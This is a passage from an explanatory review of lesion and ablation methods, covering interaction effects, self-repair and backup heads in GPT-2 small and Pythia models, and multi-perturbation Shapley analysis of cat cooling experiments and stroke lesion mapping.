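| 9.9 | name mover | 0.29 | 2.58 | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | name mover | −0.47 | 1.09 | −1.56 |
| 5.5 | helps to detect the repeated name | 1.08 | 0.02 | 1.06 |
| 8.6 | steers attention away from the repeated name | 1.21 | −0.02 | 1.24 |

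Restoring a name mover makes it write "Mary" into the output even though the rest of the model is processing text about other people. If the same head is corrupted in a clean run, other heads, including backup heads, can still supply the name, which makes up for much of the loss. Head 9.6 ranks 142nd of 144 by the effect of corrupting it, so one could easily mistake it for a head that hinders the task.

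Restoring instead understates the importance of heads 5.5 and 8.6. Restoring their signal about which name to ignore has little effect when the sentence repeats no name and contains no "Mary" for the later heads to copy. Of the nine circuit heads that detect the repetition or prepare for it, only one ranks in the top 26 by restoring effect, while all nine do by corrupting effect.

### Corrupting many parts at once

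The effects of corrupting components one at a time also don't reliably predict the effect of corrupting them together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the total loss is the sum of the individual effects plus a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more of the corrupted components, which is the Möbius decomposition applied to losses.

In another task, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence about an event by giving a year later than the one in which the event began. Ablating one early MLP block reduced the score by 0.374, ablating the next reduced it by 0.517, and ablating both reduced it by 1.107. The cross-interaction is 1.107 − 0.374 − 0.517 = 0.216. It is calculated from losses, so a positive value here indicates redundancy. An OR has a cross-interaction of +1, although its interaction in the previous calculation was −1.

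Cross-interactions between large groups can produce strange results. In the indirect-object task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gave heads their activity from sentences with three different names:

| Heads corrupted | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Corrupting every head did less harm than corrupting the circuit alone for 860 of the 1,000 sentence pairs. This is because the other 118 heads help the model while the circuit works but push it towards the wrong name once the circuit is disabled, so corrupting them at that point raises the score by about 1.1.

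This complicates a common test of a circuit, which is to remove it and check that performance collapses. The circuit appears to account for 129 per cent of the combined effect of all the heads. Part of the 4.75 is harm done by the remaining heads under conditions that never occur in the intact model, so the test doesn't isolate the circuit's own contribution.

### Choosing and reporting a method

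Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend measuring the interaction and using it as a diagnostic. They don't recommend removing it, because the restoring effect that remains has failures of its own. A large interaction is a sign that a component's importance depends on the inputs, and that a ranking of single components may miss mechanisms that only appear in combination. This seems good advice, and following it takes only one more patched run for each component and pair of inputs, since all components share the clean and corrupted runs.

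The interaction can't replace testing components in combination, because it doesn't identify which other components are involved. Heads that detect the repeated name and heads that push towards the wrong name both have positive interactions. But ablating an S-inhibition head makes the detecting heads matter less and reduces the harm done by the wrong-name heads. Only tests on pairs of heads revealed this difference. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could also compare their results with roles that Wang and colleagues had already established by ablating groups of heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues caution that interactions will be hard to interpret in models where functions are spread over many components.

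Averages can also hide large differences between sentences. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the restoring effect across sentences was larger than its average.

Choosing nearly identical clean and corrupted inputs can make corrupting and restoring agree, but it can also hide parts that matter. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the input only by swapping the two names, head 5.5 dropped out of the top 26 by corrupting effect, although it ranks second when all the names change. The swapped sentence still repeats a name, so the activity of a head that detects repetition should change little.

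## What happens when other parts compensate for the damage?

A brain can compensate for damage slowly or immediately. Over weeks or months, surviving tissue can form new connections, and a patient may learn to do an old task in a different way. But intact circuits can also behave differently straight away, because the lesion has changed the signals they receive. The recovery of Sprague's cats after their second operation is probably an example of immediate compensation, since releasing a circuit from inhibition requires no learning.

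A network whose weights no longer change cannot relearn anything, but it can still compensate within a single run, because the output of later components changes when an earlier component's output is missing. Researchers call this self-repair. It uses only mechanisms that were already in the weights before the lesion.

### How researchers found self-repair

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking their circuit for the task with two names. They had found three name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output. To check that they had not missed any others, they ablated all three at once. They expected the circuit to fail, but the logit difference between the two names dropped by only 5 per cent.

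They then searched the damaged model for heads that directly affected the output and called the eight most influential ones backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two mostly copy the wrong name.

Adding the backup heads did not make the circuit fully complete. If a circuit is complete, removing some of its heads should have the same effect whether or not the rest of the model is present. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that violated this, and found some where the two results differed by up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the intact model's score. They suspected that the model could repair itself because it was trained with dropout, which rewards robustness to missing parts.

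Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in models trained without it. When they ablated one attention layer while a model recalled a fact, another attention layer compensated. Most ablations affected only a few later layers. Late MLP layers also lowered the score of the token that the model currently favoured, so they would presumably lower it less if an ablation made the model favour that token less.

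*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), by Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda, traced part of self-repair to normalisation. Before a transformer calculates its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a component usually makes the stream smaller, so what remains is divided by a smaller number and ends up larger than it otherwise would. Another part came from a small number of MLP neurons that counteract an earlier head, and do so less when that head is removed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) similarly reported that a layer tends to reduce the effect of the one before it.

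After a component is removed, a later component can appear to take over its function when it has only stopped counteracting it. Suppose a name mover head adds 3 to the logit difference and a later head subtracts a third of whatever the name mover adds, so that together they contribute 2. Removing the name mover lowers the logit difference by only 2, although it was adding 3, because the later head's contribution rises from −1 to 0.

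### Conditional co-ablation

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small hide each other's importance. The intact model's logit difference on the paper's sentences was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of the losses from single removals | Loss from removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
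| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all 11 heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the single removals added together, which is a sign of redundancy. Neither group looks important while the other is intact. With all 11 removed, about half the logit difference remains, so other components must also contribute.

Conditional co-ablation is a method for finding backups like these. The researcher first chooses a primary set P, here the three name movers. The method then measures the effect of ablating each other component u twice, once in the intact model and once with P already removed. The score is the growth in that effect:

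score(u) = size(z_P − z_P,u) − size(z − z_u)

Here z is the list of logits for every token in the vocabulary, and the subscripts show what has been removed. Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, so the size of a change ignores any shift that all tokens share. For a list of logit changes v, it is the variance

size(v) = Σ p_i (v_i − v̄)²

averaged over the test sentences, where p_i is the intact model's probability for token i and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities.

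The subtraction distinguishes parts that become important after the damage from parts that were already important, as the lamp with two batteries shows. If battery A is the primary set, removing battery B changes nothing in the intact device but puts out the light once A is gone, so B scores 1. The bulb scores 0 because removing it puts out the light in both cases. A coat of paint also scores 0 because removing it never affects the light.

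When the primary set has several components, the change in a candidate's effect combines all its interactions with them, in pairs and in larger groups. These interactions don't have to be measured separately, so testing 141 candidate heads takes only 283 ablated runs of the model per sentence.

### Why the intact network can hide a backup

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups cannot be detected without damaging the primary set. Their proof uses a system that works like the batteries when the lamp is in place. With batteries of adjustable strength, the brightness is A + (1 − A) × B, so when A is at full strength, removing B has no effect and the slope for B is zero. A disconnected third battery with the same charge as B has the same activity, slope and single-lesion effect, so any score calculated from those measurements must rate the two equally, and only weakening A reveals which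 one is the backup.

The proof covers scores based on measuring one component at a time, so it doesn't rule out comparing components or examining what they attend to. Heads whose activity rises and falls with that of the name movers in the intact model are very often backups, and a measure of this co-activation identifies backups almost as well as conditional co-ablation does. Real backups are also rarely completely dormant, so even a single ablation may give a weak hint.

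### How well the method finds known backups

Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads and checked how high the eight known backup heads ranked. They scored the ranking by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect one scores 1.

| Ranking by | Where measured | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of single ablation | intact model | 0.603 |
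| Best gradient method | intact model | 0.665 |
| Co-activation with the name movers | intact model | 0.93 |
| Effect of ablation | name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in the best gradient method's score | both | 0.938 |
| Growth in the ablation effect | both | 0.941 |

Comparing the two states matters much more than how one estimates a head's effect, because the best gradient method does nearly as well as real ablation when it makes the same comparison. Even with a high ROC-AUC, the top of the list can still include heads that aren't backups. Four of the eight backups were in the top eight, and six were in the top twenty.

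The method finds these backups only if the researcher removes the heads they back up. To test whether removing any important heads would produce the same ranking, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for those most similar to the name movers in the damage they cause when removed, the overall change they make to the output, and their depth in the model. With the 16 closest matches as primary sets, the average ROC-AUC was 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

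Normalisation doesn't explain the result either. Gong and colleagues repeated the test with normalisation fixed at the intact model's values. The backups kept about 80 per cent of their growth, and the ROC-AUC rose to 0.983.

Gong and colleagues also added up what each group of heads writes directly to the logit difference:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
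| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |

The paper stresses the backup heads, whose contribution roughly triples, but the other heads make up for slightly more of the loss than the backups do. These other heads include two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, which write against the name they attend to and so have less to oppose once the name movers are removed. A large part of the repair may therefore come from reduced opposition.

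To test whether the backups' response matters, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their normal output so that they could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This is about a quarter of the network's total compensation, which had made up for about 2.2 of the 2.5 that the name movers used to add. Other heads may have compensated for the held backups, so 0.57 could understate the backups' effect.

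The evidence from other circuits is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their score with a direct measure of repair, the harm done by preventing each head from responding, in 12 cases. The rank correlation was positive in 11 but averaged only 0.12. They also tested eight other models on induction, the ability to continue a sequence that has appeared before. In every model, removing the highest-scoring heads along with the main induction heads did more damage than removing random ones. But on average, the best gradient method did just as well using only the intact model (6.9 times the damage of random heads, against 6.7).

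The method also finds backups only for a primary set of components that is already known. GPT-2 small's circuit for two names is the only circuit for which researchers have a list of backups to check the results against.

### Counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues argue that some components oppose a component in proportion to its signal even before it is lesioned, and that the lesion removes this opposition rather than causing anything to take over. Complete removal can't distinguish an opposing component from one that switches on after the lesion, because it shows the system only with the full signal and with none. They therefore changed the signal gradually.

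They asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for more than half of the preference for the right answer. For each pair of statements, they set a core neuron's activation to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2) × Δ

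where m is the midpoint between its activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the statement being tested. The dose λ is 1 for the normal activation, 0 for the midpoint, which favours neither answer, and −1 for the activation that belongs to the partner.

Suppose a core neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. For the true statement, m is 4 and Δ is −4, so doses of 1, 0 and −1 set the activation to 6, 4 and 2. Setting the activation to zero corresponds to a dose of −2, well below the value for the false statement. An experimenter who did this to remove the neuron's signal would instead reverse and double it.

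At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution of other units by swapping in their activations on the partner statement and seeing how much of the preference for the right answer disappeared. They had chosen these units, mostly single neurons, because their weights raise or lower the logits of words to do with truth and falsehood. Between doses of 1 and −1, the contribution of a unit r roughly followed a straight line:

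E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r × λ

Here own_r is what the unit contributes independently of the core, which can differ between true and false statements. The slope γ_r measures the unit's coupling to the core. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, while a unit with a positive slope passes the signal on.

Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. For example, one neuron in the Qwen model has a fitted contribution on true statements of −2.9 at the normal dose, −1.8 at the midpoint and −0.6 at full reversal. If an experimenter neutralised the core, this neuron's contribution would seem to improve by 1.2, although it would still favour the wrong answer. The proportion of counterweights may differ among units chosen in another way.

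After fitting the lines, Ahmad and colleagues tested them at two new doses, 1/2 and −1/2. The lines explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variation in contributions at these doses, depending on the model. This is evidence against an abrupt switch, but it doesn't show that the relationship is exactly linear, since a slightly curved line fitted the new results better.

The couplings seem to be built into the weights. The more closely a unit's input weights matched what the core writes, the stronger its coupling tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. The match doesn't show whether a unit will oppose or support the core.

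Ahmad and colleagues then tried GPT-2 small, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and swapping the two names to vary the core's signal. Of the ten other heads in the known circuit that come late enough to respond, seven followed the law, all as counterweights. The strongest was the negative name mover 10.7, with a slope of −0.89 compared with −0.13 for the next. The other negative name mover, 11.10, gave a curve instead of a line. The curve became a line when they varied 10.7 together with the core, so 11.10 had mostly been responding to changes in 10.7.

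### Where the two accounts conflict

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. As battery A's output falls from 1 to 0, battery B's contribution rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. B therefore fits both Gong and colleagues' definition of a dormant backup and Ahmad and colleagues' definition of a counterweight. "Counterweight" refers to the slope of the line, so it doesn't imply that the component did any harm in the intact system.

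Components also differ in whether they were doing harm before the lesion. Head 10.7 writes against the correct name in the intact model, so its response can fairly be described as reduced opposition. The eight backups together add 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model and 1.68 after the lesion. Removing opposition can raise a contribution only as far as zero, so these heads must be supporting the correct name more than before.

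The accounts do conflict over whether any component is practically uncoupled from the core in the intact model and responds only after severe damage. Ahmad and colleagues accept that such a component would refute their explanation wherever it occurred, and that they haven't ruled one out.

Gong and colleagues' own data bear on this. They weakened the three name movers in steps and measured how much the logit difference dropped when they also ablated a backup:

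| Name movers weakened by | Average drop from ablating a backup |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

This is almost exactly a straight line that rises from the first step, which favours a coupling that is always present. But these are averages over eight heads, and heads that switch on at different levels of damage could also average to a line.

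Damaging the name movers can't change the output of two of the eight heads, 9.0 and 9.7. These two run in parallel with name movers 9.6 and 9.9, which are in the same layer, and the third name mover is in a later layer. If 9.0 and 9.7 matter more after the lesion, it must be because later processing increases the effect of their output.

Four of the six backups that can respond followed Ahmad and colleagues' law. The other two, heads 10.1 and 10.6, had slopes too close to zero to measure. Yet Gong and colleagues present 10.6 as a typical dormant backup, because its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when they remove the name movers.

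The difference may come from the perturbation. Ahmad and colleagues changed which name the name movers favoured but never removed their output, so a head that responds to the absence of any name would not have reacted. For a single neuron, zero is just another dose, but an attention head outputs a long list of numbers, and setting them all to zero can change much more than the balance between two names. Another possibility is that head 10.6 has a small slope that Ahmad and colleagues' test could not detect.

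A decisive experiment would weaken heads 9.6 and 9.9 in many small steps, from full strength to removal, and measure the contributions of 10.1 and 10.6 separately at each step. If a head's contribution rises from the first step, it was already coupled to the weakened heads before the lesion. If its contribution stays flat and then rises sharply, the lesion recruited it. Repeating the experiment with swapped names would show whether the head responds to the wrong name or to a missing one.

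### Repair in larger models

Most of this evidence comes from a small model released in 2019, and self-repair seems to become less effective as models grow. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied the task with two names in six Pythia models, which have between 410 million and 12 billion parameters and learned from the same text in the same order. They ablated heads that retrieve the correct name and split the result into separate amounts:

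fall in the score = contribution removed − released suppression − backup response − effect of normalisation

Released suppression is the change in heads that normally lower the score of the name the model is about to give. The backup response is the total change in all other heads and MLP layers.

In GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, ablating ten retrieval heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Released suppression accounted for 0.32 logits, the backup response for 0.51, and normalisation for most of the rest. Rushing and Nanda were therefore probably right that self-repair has several causes. These figures don't settle the dispute about recruitment, because the backup response also includes any counterweights that the tests for suppression heads missed.

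To compare models fairly, Gupta and colleagues removed a similar direct contribution from each, about 0.8 logits. They then repeated the ablation while holding the main backup heads at their normal output, and again while holding the suppression heads as well:

| Parameters | Contribution removed | Fall in score | With backups held | With suppression heads also held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
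| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The three smallest models performed slightly better on average after the lesion, while the performance of the three largest fell by more than half of the contribution removed. A researcher using only single or small-group lesions could therefore conclude that the retrieval heads do nothing in a small model and a lot in a large one, even though they contribute about the same in both.

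Small models have more suppression to release. In the intact 410-million-parameter model, the suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the final score, compared with 0.2 logits in the largest model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models first overshoot, favouring the correct name too strongly in their middle layers, and then reduce that preference. The preference peaked before the last layer in the four smaller models but not in the two largest. Suppression and overshoot also broadly rose and fell together during training, although this doesn't prove that one causes the other.

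The largest model still has backups, since preventing its main ones from responding raised the loss from 0.58 to 0.88. But it took 34 heads to account for 90 per cent of the helpful response, compared with one in the 1-billion-parameter model. Gupta and colleagues think other heads may respond in the opposite direction and cancel much of the benefit, but they haven't tested this.

The evidence is too limited and mixed to conclude that large models have little redundancy. Gupta and colleagues compared models within one family on one task, though they found a similar trend in a second family, OPT. Kim and colleagues blocked many heads at once during a different task and found signs of more redundant heads in larger vision-language models.

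Developers often store a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, and self-repair can also hide the damage this causes. When Gupta and colleagues deliberately used a crude version of this method on ten retrieval heads in the smallest Pythia model, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits but the score fell by only 0.54. With a more careful method, the share of the damage that reached the output was 55 per cent in the smallest model and 91 per cent in the largest. A developer who tested such compression only on a small model could therefore underestimate the harm it would do to a large one.

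## How well do these methods work on brains and cells?

Researchers can ablate thousands of combinations of attention heads without permanently changing the model. They can run far fewer tests on animals and cells, and they can't choose the lesions in stroke patients. Most of the results needed to calculate a Shapley value are then missing, so the accuracy of multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA) is limited by the quality of whatever researchers substitute for them.

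### Cooling the brains of cats

Two areas in each half of a cat's brain help it turn towards things on the opposite side. One is a patch of posterior parietal cortex, and the other is the superior colliculus, the midbrain structure that Sprague destroyed in his cats. Lomber and Payne (1996), in *Removal of two halves restores the whole*, switched these areas off by cooling them. Cooling either area on one side made the cats ignore the opposite half of their visual field. Cooling the same area on the other side as well reversed this neglect, so the cats had not been blind on the neglected side. *Application of Parallel Factor Analysis (PARAFAC) to electrophysiological data* describes the neglect as an attention deficit caused by an imbalance between the hemispheres.

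Cooling can even make up for permanent damage. Lomber, Payne and colleagues (2002), in *Restoration of visual orienting into a cortically blind hemifield*, removed all the adjoining visual areas from one hemisphere in two cats. Cooling parietal cortex or the superior colliculus then restored the cats' ability to turn towards the blind side.

Four areas give 16 possible lesion configurations, few enough for MSA. *Fair localization of function via multi-lesion analysis* (Keinan et al., 2004) first applied MSA to these experiments. *Causal functional contributions and interactions in the attention network of the brain* (Zavaglia and Hilgetag, 2016) analysed them in more detail, using the cats' ability to turn to the left as the performance score. The two areas on the right contributed most, while those on the left had negative contributions. Interactions between the hemispheres were synergistic.

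A simplified version that treats each hemisphere's areas as one element shows where these results come from:

| Right areas | Left areas | Does the cat turn to the left? | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| working | working | yes | 1 |
| cooled | working | no | 0 |
| working | cooled | yes | 1 |
| cooled | cooled | yes | 1 |

The Shapley values are +1/2 for the right areas and −1/2 for the left ones, and the interaction is +1. The two connections that could freeze the game-playing network have the same values and interaction. In both cases, switching off the element with the negative value helps only if the other one is already off.

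Zavaglia and Hilgetag also found that the two areas within a hemisphere were redundant, which is harder to explain. Cooling either right area alone causes severe neglect, so neither can stand in for the other while the left side is working. The redundancy must come from configurations in which some of the left areas are off too. Zavaglia and Hilgetag had to predict the results of some configurations, so they tested how changes in the data affected the contributions. Small changes made little difference, but changing the kind of result, such as from neglect to normal turning, did affect the contributions. With only 16 configurations, one wrong prediction of that kind could change them a lot.

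### When blood vessels choose the lesions

A stroke usually happens when an artery becomes blocked and the tissue it supplies dies. Strokes therefore tend to damage regions that share an artery at the same time, whether or not those regions work together.

The standard way to study such patients is voxel-based lesion-symptom mapping. Researchers divide brain scans into small cubes called voxels. For each voxel, they compare the test scores of patients with and without damage there, and mark the voxel on a map if the difference is statistically significant. The method is univariate, meaning that it tests one voxel at a time, whereas multivariate methods such as MSA analyze all the damaged places together.

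Suppose an ability depends only on region A, which shares an artery with region B. Of 100 patients, 40 have damage to both regions, 10 only to A, 10 only to B and 40 to neither. Everyone with damage to A has lost the ability.

| Region | Lost the ability, among patients with damage there | Lost the ability, among the others |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| B | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |

B contributes nothing to the ability, but any significance test would mark it as involved. Looking at both regions together can avoid this mistake, because the ten patients with damage only to B kept the ability. Without those ten patients, no method could rule B out.

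The region most strongly linked to the loss of an ability can also be the wrong one. Suppose instead that regions A and C are redundant, so that a patient loses the ability only if both are destroyed, and that B lies between them. Twenty patients have small strokes in A, twenty have small strokes in C, and twenty have large strokes that destroy all three regions. The other forty have no damage to any of them. All 20 patients with damage to B have lost the ability, compared with only half of the 40 patients with damage to A. B therefore appears to be the exact location of the ability, although it plays no part in it.

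In 2014 Mah and colleagues used simulated deficits to show that correlated damage can seriously mislead univariate methods. In one example, a simulation of spatial neglect, the univariate maps highlighted the superior temporal gyrus, a fold along the top of the temporal lobe, and researchers could easily have mistaken this fold for a critical region.

### A simulation with known answers

In real patients, nobody knows which brain regions contribute to an ability. Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) therefore combined real lesions with made-up abilities in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*. They used the lesions of 581 stroke patients, the same ones that Mah's group had used, and divided the cortex into 41 Brodmann areas, a standard numbered division based on cell structure. They chose one or two areas to underlie each ability and calculated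 every patient's score from the damage to those areas.

In the binary simulations, an area was either intact or lesioned, and so was the ability. In the graded ones, the score depended on how much of the source area had survived. The simulation compared four methods:

- lesion-symptom correlation, which correlates the damage to an area with the score
- lesion-symptom mapping, applied to whole areas instead of voxels
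- a machine-learning method that measures how much worse its predictions become without information about an area
- MSA

Accuracy was the share of areas that a method correctly classified as contributing or not. With one binary source area, it was 33 per cent for correlation, 48 per cent for lesion-symptom mapping and 100 per cent for both multivariate methods. All four methods always found the true area, but lesion-symptom mapping also marked about 21 of the 40 others. The simulation also measured how much of the total contribution each method gave to the wrong areas:

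| Simulated ability | Mapping: accuracy | Mapping: credit to wrong areas | MSA: accuracy | MSA: credit to wrong areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One area, binary | 48% | 88% | 100% | 0% |
| One area, graded | 46% | 87% | 95% | 7% |
| Two areas, binary, synergy | 35% | 86% | 100% | 0% |
| Two areas, binary, redundancy | 47% | 86% | 93% | 12% |
| Two areas, binary, mutual inhibition | 47% | 85% | 95% | 7% |
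| Two areas, graded, synergy | 33% | 87% | 59% | 18% |
| Two areas, graded, "redundancy" | 33% | 87% | 64% | 19% |
| Two areas, graded, mutual inhibition | 45% | 89% | 94% | 21% |

The perfect score in the top row came from an easy test. An area counted as lesioned if its damage exceeded the median for patients with any damage there, and MSA's input data used the same cut-off. One of the 41 areas therefore matched the patients' scores exactly, and the predictor, a regression tree, can find such a match with one yes-or-no split. Lesion-symptom mapping had the same data, and the true area would have shown the strongest association there too, so a researcher who looked only at the peak of the map would have identified the right area.

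MSA's worst result, 59 per cent for graded synergy, is also less bad than it looks. In graded synergy, the simulated performance score is the intact share of one area multiplied by the intact share of the other. In simulations without noise, crediting any contribution above zero to an area that played no part counted as a mistake. MSA did this for about 19 of the other 39 areas, but together they received only 18 per cent of the total, or about 1 per cent each. Someone looking for the main contributors would probably still have found them.

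The graded "redundancy" score is the average of the two areas' intact shares, so damage to one area lowers the score by the same amount whatever the state of the other. The two areas therefore don't interact, and this is not redundancy in the usual sense. Oddly, both multivariate methods did poorly on this simple case. For one such pair, areas 39 and 44, which may both play a part in spatial neglect, MSA was 33 per cent accurate and lesion-symptom mapping 29 per cent. MSA still misplaced far less of the credit, 20 per cent against 89 per cent for lesion-symptom mapping.

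Real patients don't follow rules this exactly. Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues added noise by including patients who had a deficit although their source area was intact, and patients who had the damage but no deficit. With 10 per cent noise and one source area, MSA was 98 per cent accurate and lesion-symptom mapping was 74 per cent accurate. The noisy simulations ignored contributions below a small cut-off, so these figures aren't comparable with those in the table. With two redundant areas and 50 per cent noise, MSA assigned 53 per cent of the credit to the wrong areas, although its reported accuracy was 97 per cent. The machine-learning method assigned 96 per cent of the credit to the wrong areas, with a reported accuracy of 100 per cent. It is hard to see how a method can classify every area correctly and misplace nearly all the credit, so the results with noise are difficult to interpret.

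### Correcting for the size of the stroke

Large strokes damage more of the brain and cause more deficits, so many researchers adjust patients' scores for total lesion size before mapping them. In the simulation, this adjustment raised the accuracy of lesion-symptom mapping for one binary area from 48 to 71 per cent and cut the misplaced credit from 88 to 26 per cent. For one graded area, accuracy rose from 46 to 62 per cent, but 83 per cent of the credit was still misplaced.

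The correction is controversial. Xu and colleagues object that it penalises regions that large strokes tend to damage, even if those regions do matter. Inoue and colleagues found that it made the bias worse. DeMarco and Turkeltaub found a bias when stroke size was not adequately controlled for, but saw no need for a correction when the behaviour was unrelated to size. They recommend deciding case by case, which is sensible but requires knowing something about the answer in advance.

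### Who ran the test?

Claus Hilgetag, who helped develop MSA, also co-wrote the simulation study. His group trained the predictors for MSA in two or three ways and reported the most accurate version. They did the same for the machine-learning method, but not for the univariate ones. If they judged accuracy by agreement with the known answer, as in the rest of the paper, nobody could make this choice with real patients, for whom the answer isn't known. Choosing the best version doesn't account for a gap between 0 and 88 per cent misplaced credit, but it could have improved the weaker results.

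Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues acknowledge that other groups have reached mixed conclusions. Pustina and colleagues found their own multivariate method more accurate than voxel-based mapping. Ivanova and colleagues compared five univariate methods with eight multivariate ones, including Pustina's, and found none clearly best. Sperber and colleagues found that a multivariate method based on support vector regression also shifted its results along the blood vessels. *Multivariate analysis is sufficient for lesion-behaviour mapping* defends multivariate methods, as its title suggests.

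These studies tested different methods on different simulated deficits, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. "Multivariate" only means that a method considers several places at once, and some methods may do this badly. For MSA, an independent test would be more useful than another simulation by its developers.

### Filling in the missing patients

Even a large group of patients supplies only a tiny part of the table that MSA needs:

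| Study | Patients | Elements | Possible configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial neglect (2009) | 23 | 11 | 2,048 |
| Stroke severity, left hemisphere (2016) | 77 | 8 | 256 |
| Stroke severity, right hemisphere (2016) | 72 | 8 | 256 |
| Simulated abilities (2024) | 581 | 41 | 2.2 trillion |
| Movement (2025) | 272 | 151 | about 3 × 10^45 |

Researchers train a predictor on the patients they have and use it to estimate the missing scores. In the neglect study, Kaufman, Serfaty and colleagues asked patients to mark the middle of a line, which people with neglect place too far to one side. They predicted the score for each untested configuration from the patients with the most similar damage. They found that four of the 11 regions mattered. Three are in or near the parietal lobe, and the fourth is the thalamus, deep in the brain. But the study's 23 patients could cover at most about 1 per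 cent of the configurations. *Game Theoretical Mapping of Causal Interactions Underlying Visuo-Spatial Attention*, a later study of attention, had only 25 patients.

Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues examined how much the predictor matters. They used scores on the National Institutes of Health Stroke Scale, a standard examination that adds up points for problems with movement, speech, vision and other abilities. The patients' scores ranged from 0 to 21, where higher scores mean worse impairment.

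They first had to decide how much damage makes a region count as lesioned. With a cut-off of 50 per cent, hardly any regions did, and the patients supplied only four different configurations for the left hemisphere and six for the right. They therefore set the cut-off for each region at the median damage among patients with any damage there, which gave 37 configurations for the left and 40 for the right. But strokes usually destroy only a small part of a large region such as the frontal lobe, so a "lesioned" frontal lobe may be mostly intact. Its contribution then reflects the effect of a typical stroke there rather than the effect of losing the whole lobe.

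The alternative is to train the predictor on the exact percentage of damage and then ask it about regions that are completely intact or completely destroyed. This uses more of the information in the scans, but few patients have lost a whole lobe, so the predictor has to extrapolate. The two approaches can rank the regions quite differently:

| Comparison | Rank correlation, left hemisphere | Rank correlation, right hemisphere |
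|---|---|---|
| Cut-off or exact damage, linear predictor | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Cut-off or exact damage, nonlinear predictor | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Linear or nonlinear predictor, cut-off | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Linear or nonlinear predictor, exact damage | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| All configurations or 100 random orders, cut-off and linear predictor | 0.98 | 0.95 |

With only eight regions, these correlations are rough. Still, the bottom row shows that sampling the orders barely changes the ranking. The rows above it show that the choice of predictor and training data can change it completely. Correlations between 0.17 and 0.78 hardly support the claim by Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues that the two predictors give similar results.

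They recommend using the cut-off with the linear predictor. When they left out each patient in turn, this combination predicted the missing score to within three points for 54 per cent of patients with left-sided strokes and 53 per cent of those with right-sided ones. With shuffled scores, the figures were 36 and 34 per cent. The contributions were negative for the left thalamus and the right putamen, another structure deep in the brain, which would mean that damage there improves patients' scores on average. This could be a paradoxical lesion effect, but the predictions are so rough that it could just as well be an error.

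MSA on stroke patients therefore makes the same assumptions as any lesion study, and also assumes that the predictor is right about combinations of damage that strokes rarely or never cause. As with the yeast and worm data, leaving out one case at a time can't test this. In the example where large strokes destroyed A, B and C together, a regression tree could predict every patient's outcome perfectly using only damage to B. MSA would then attribute the function entirely to B, as a univariate map would.

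### Weakness on the left side

Of these studies, the one with the most elements concerns movement, which is a good test because neurologists already know much about which parts of the brain control it. Toba, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke*, examined 272 patients about six months after their strokes. They divided the brain into 150 elements, which included regions of grey matter and tracts (the bundles of nerve fibres that connect them), plus one for the rest of the brain. They analysed only weakness of the left arm and leg, which 30 patients had.

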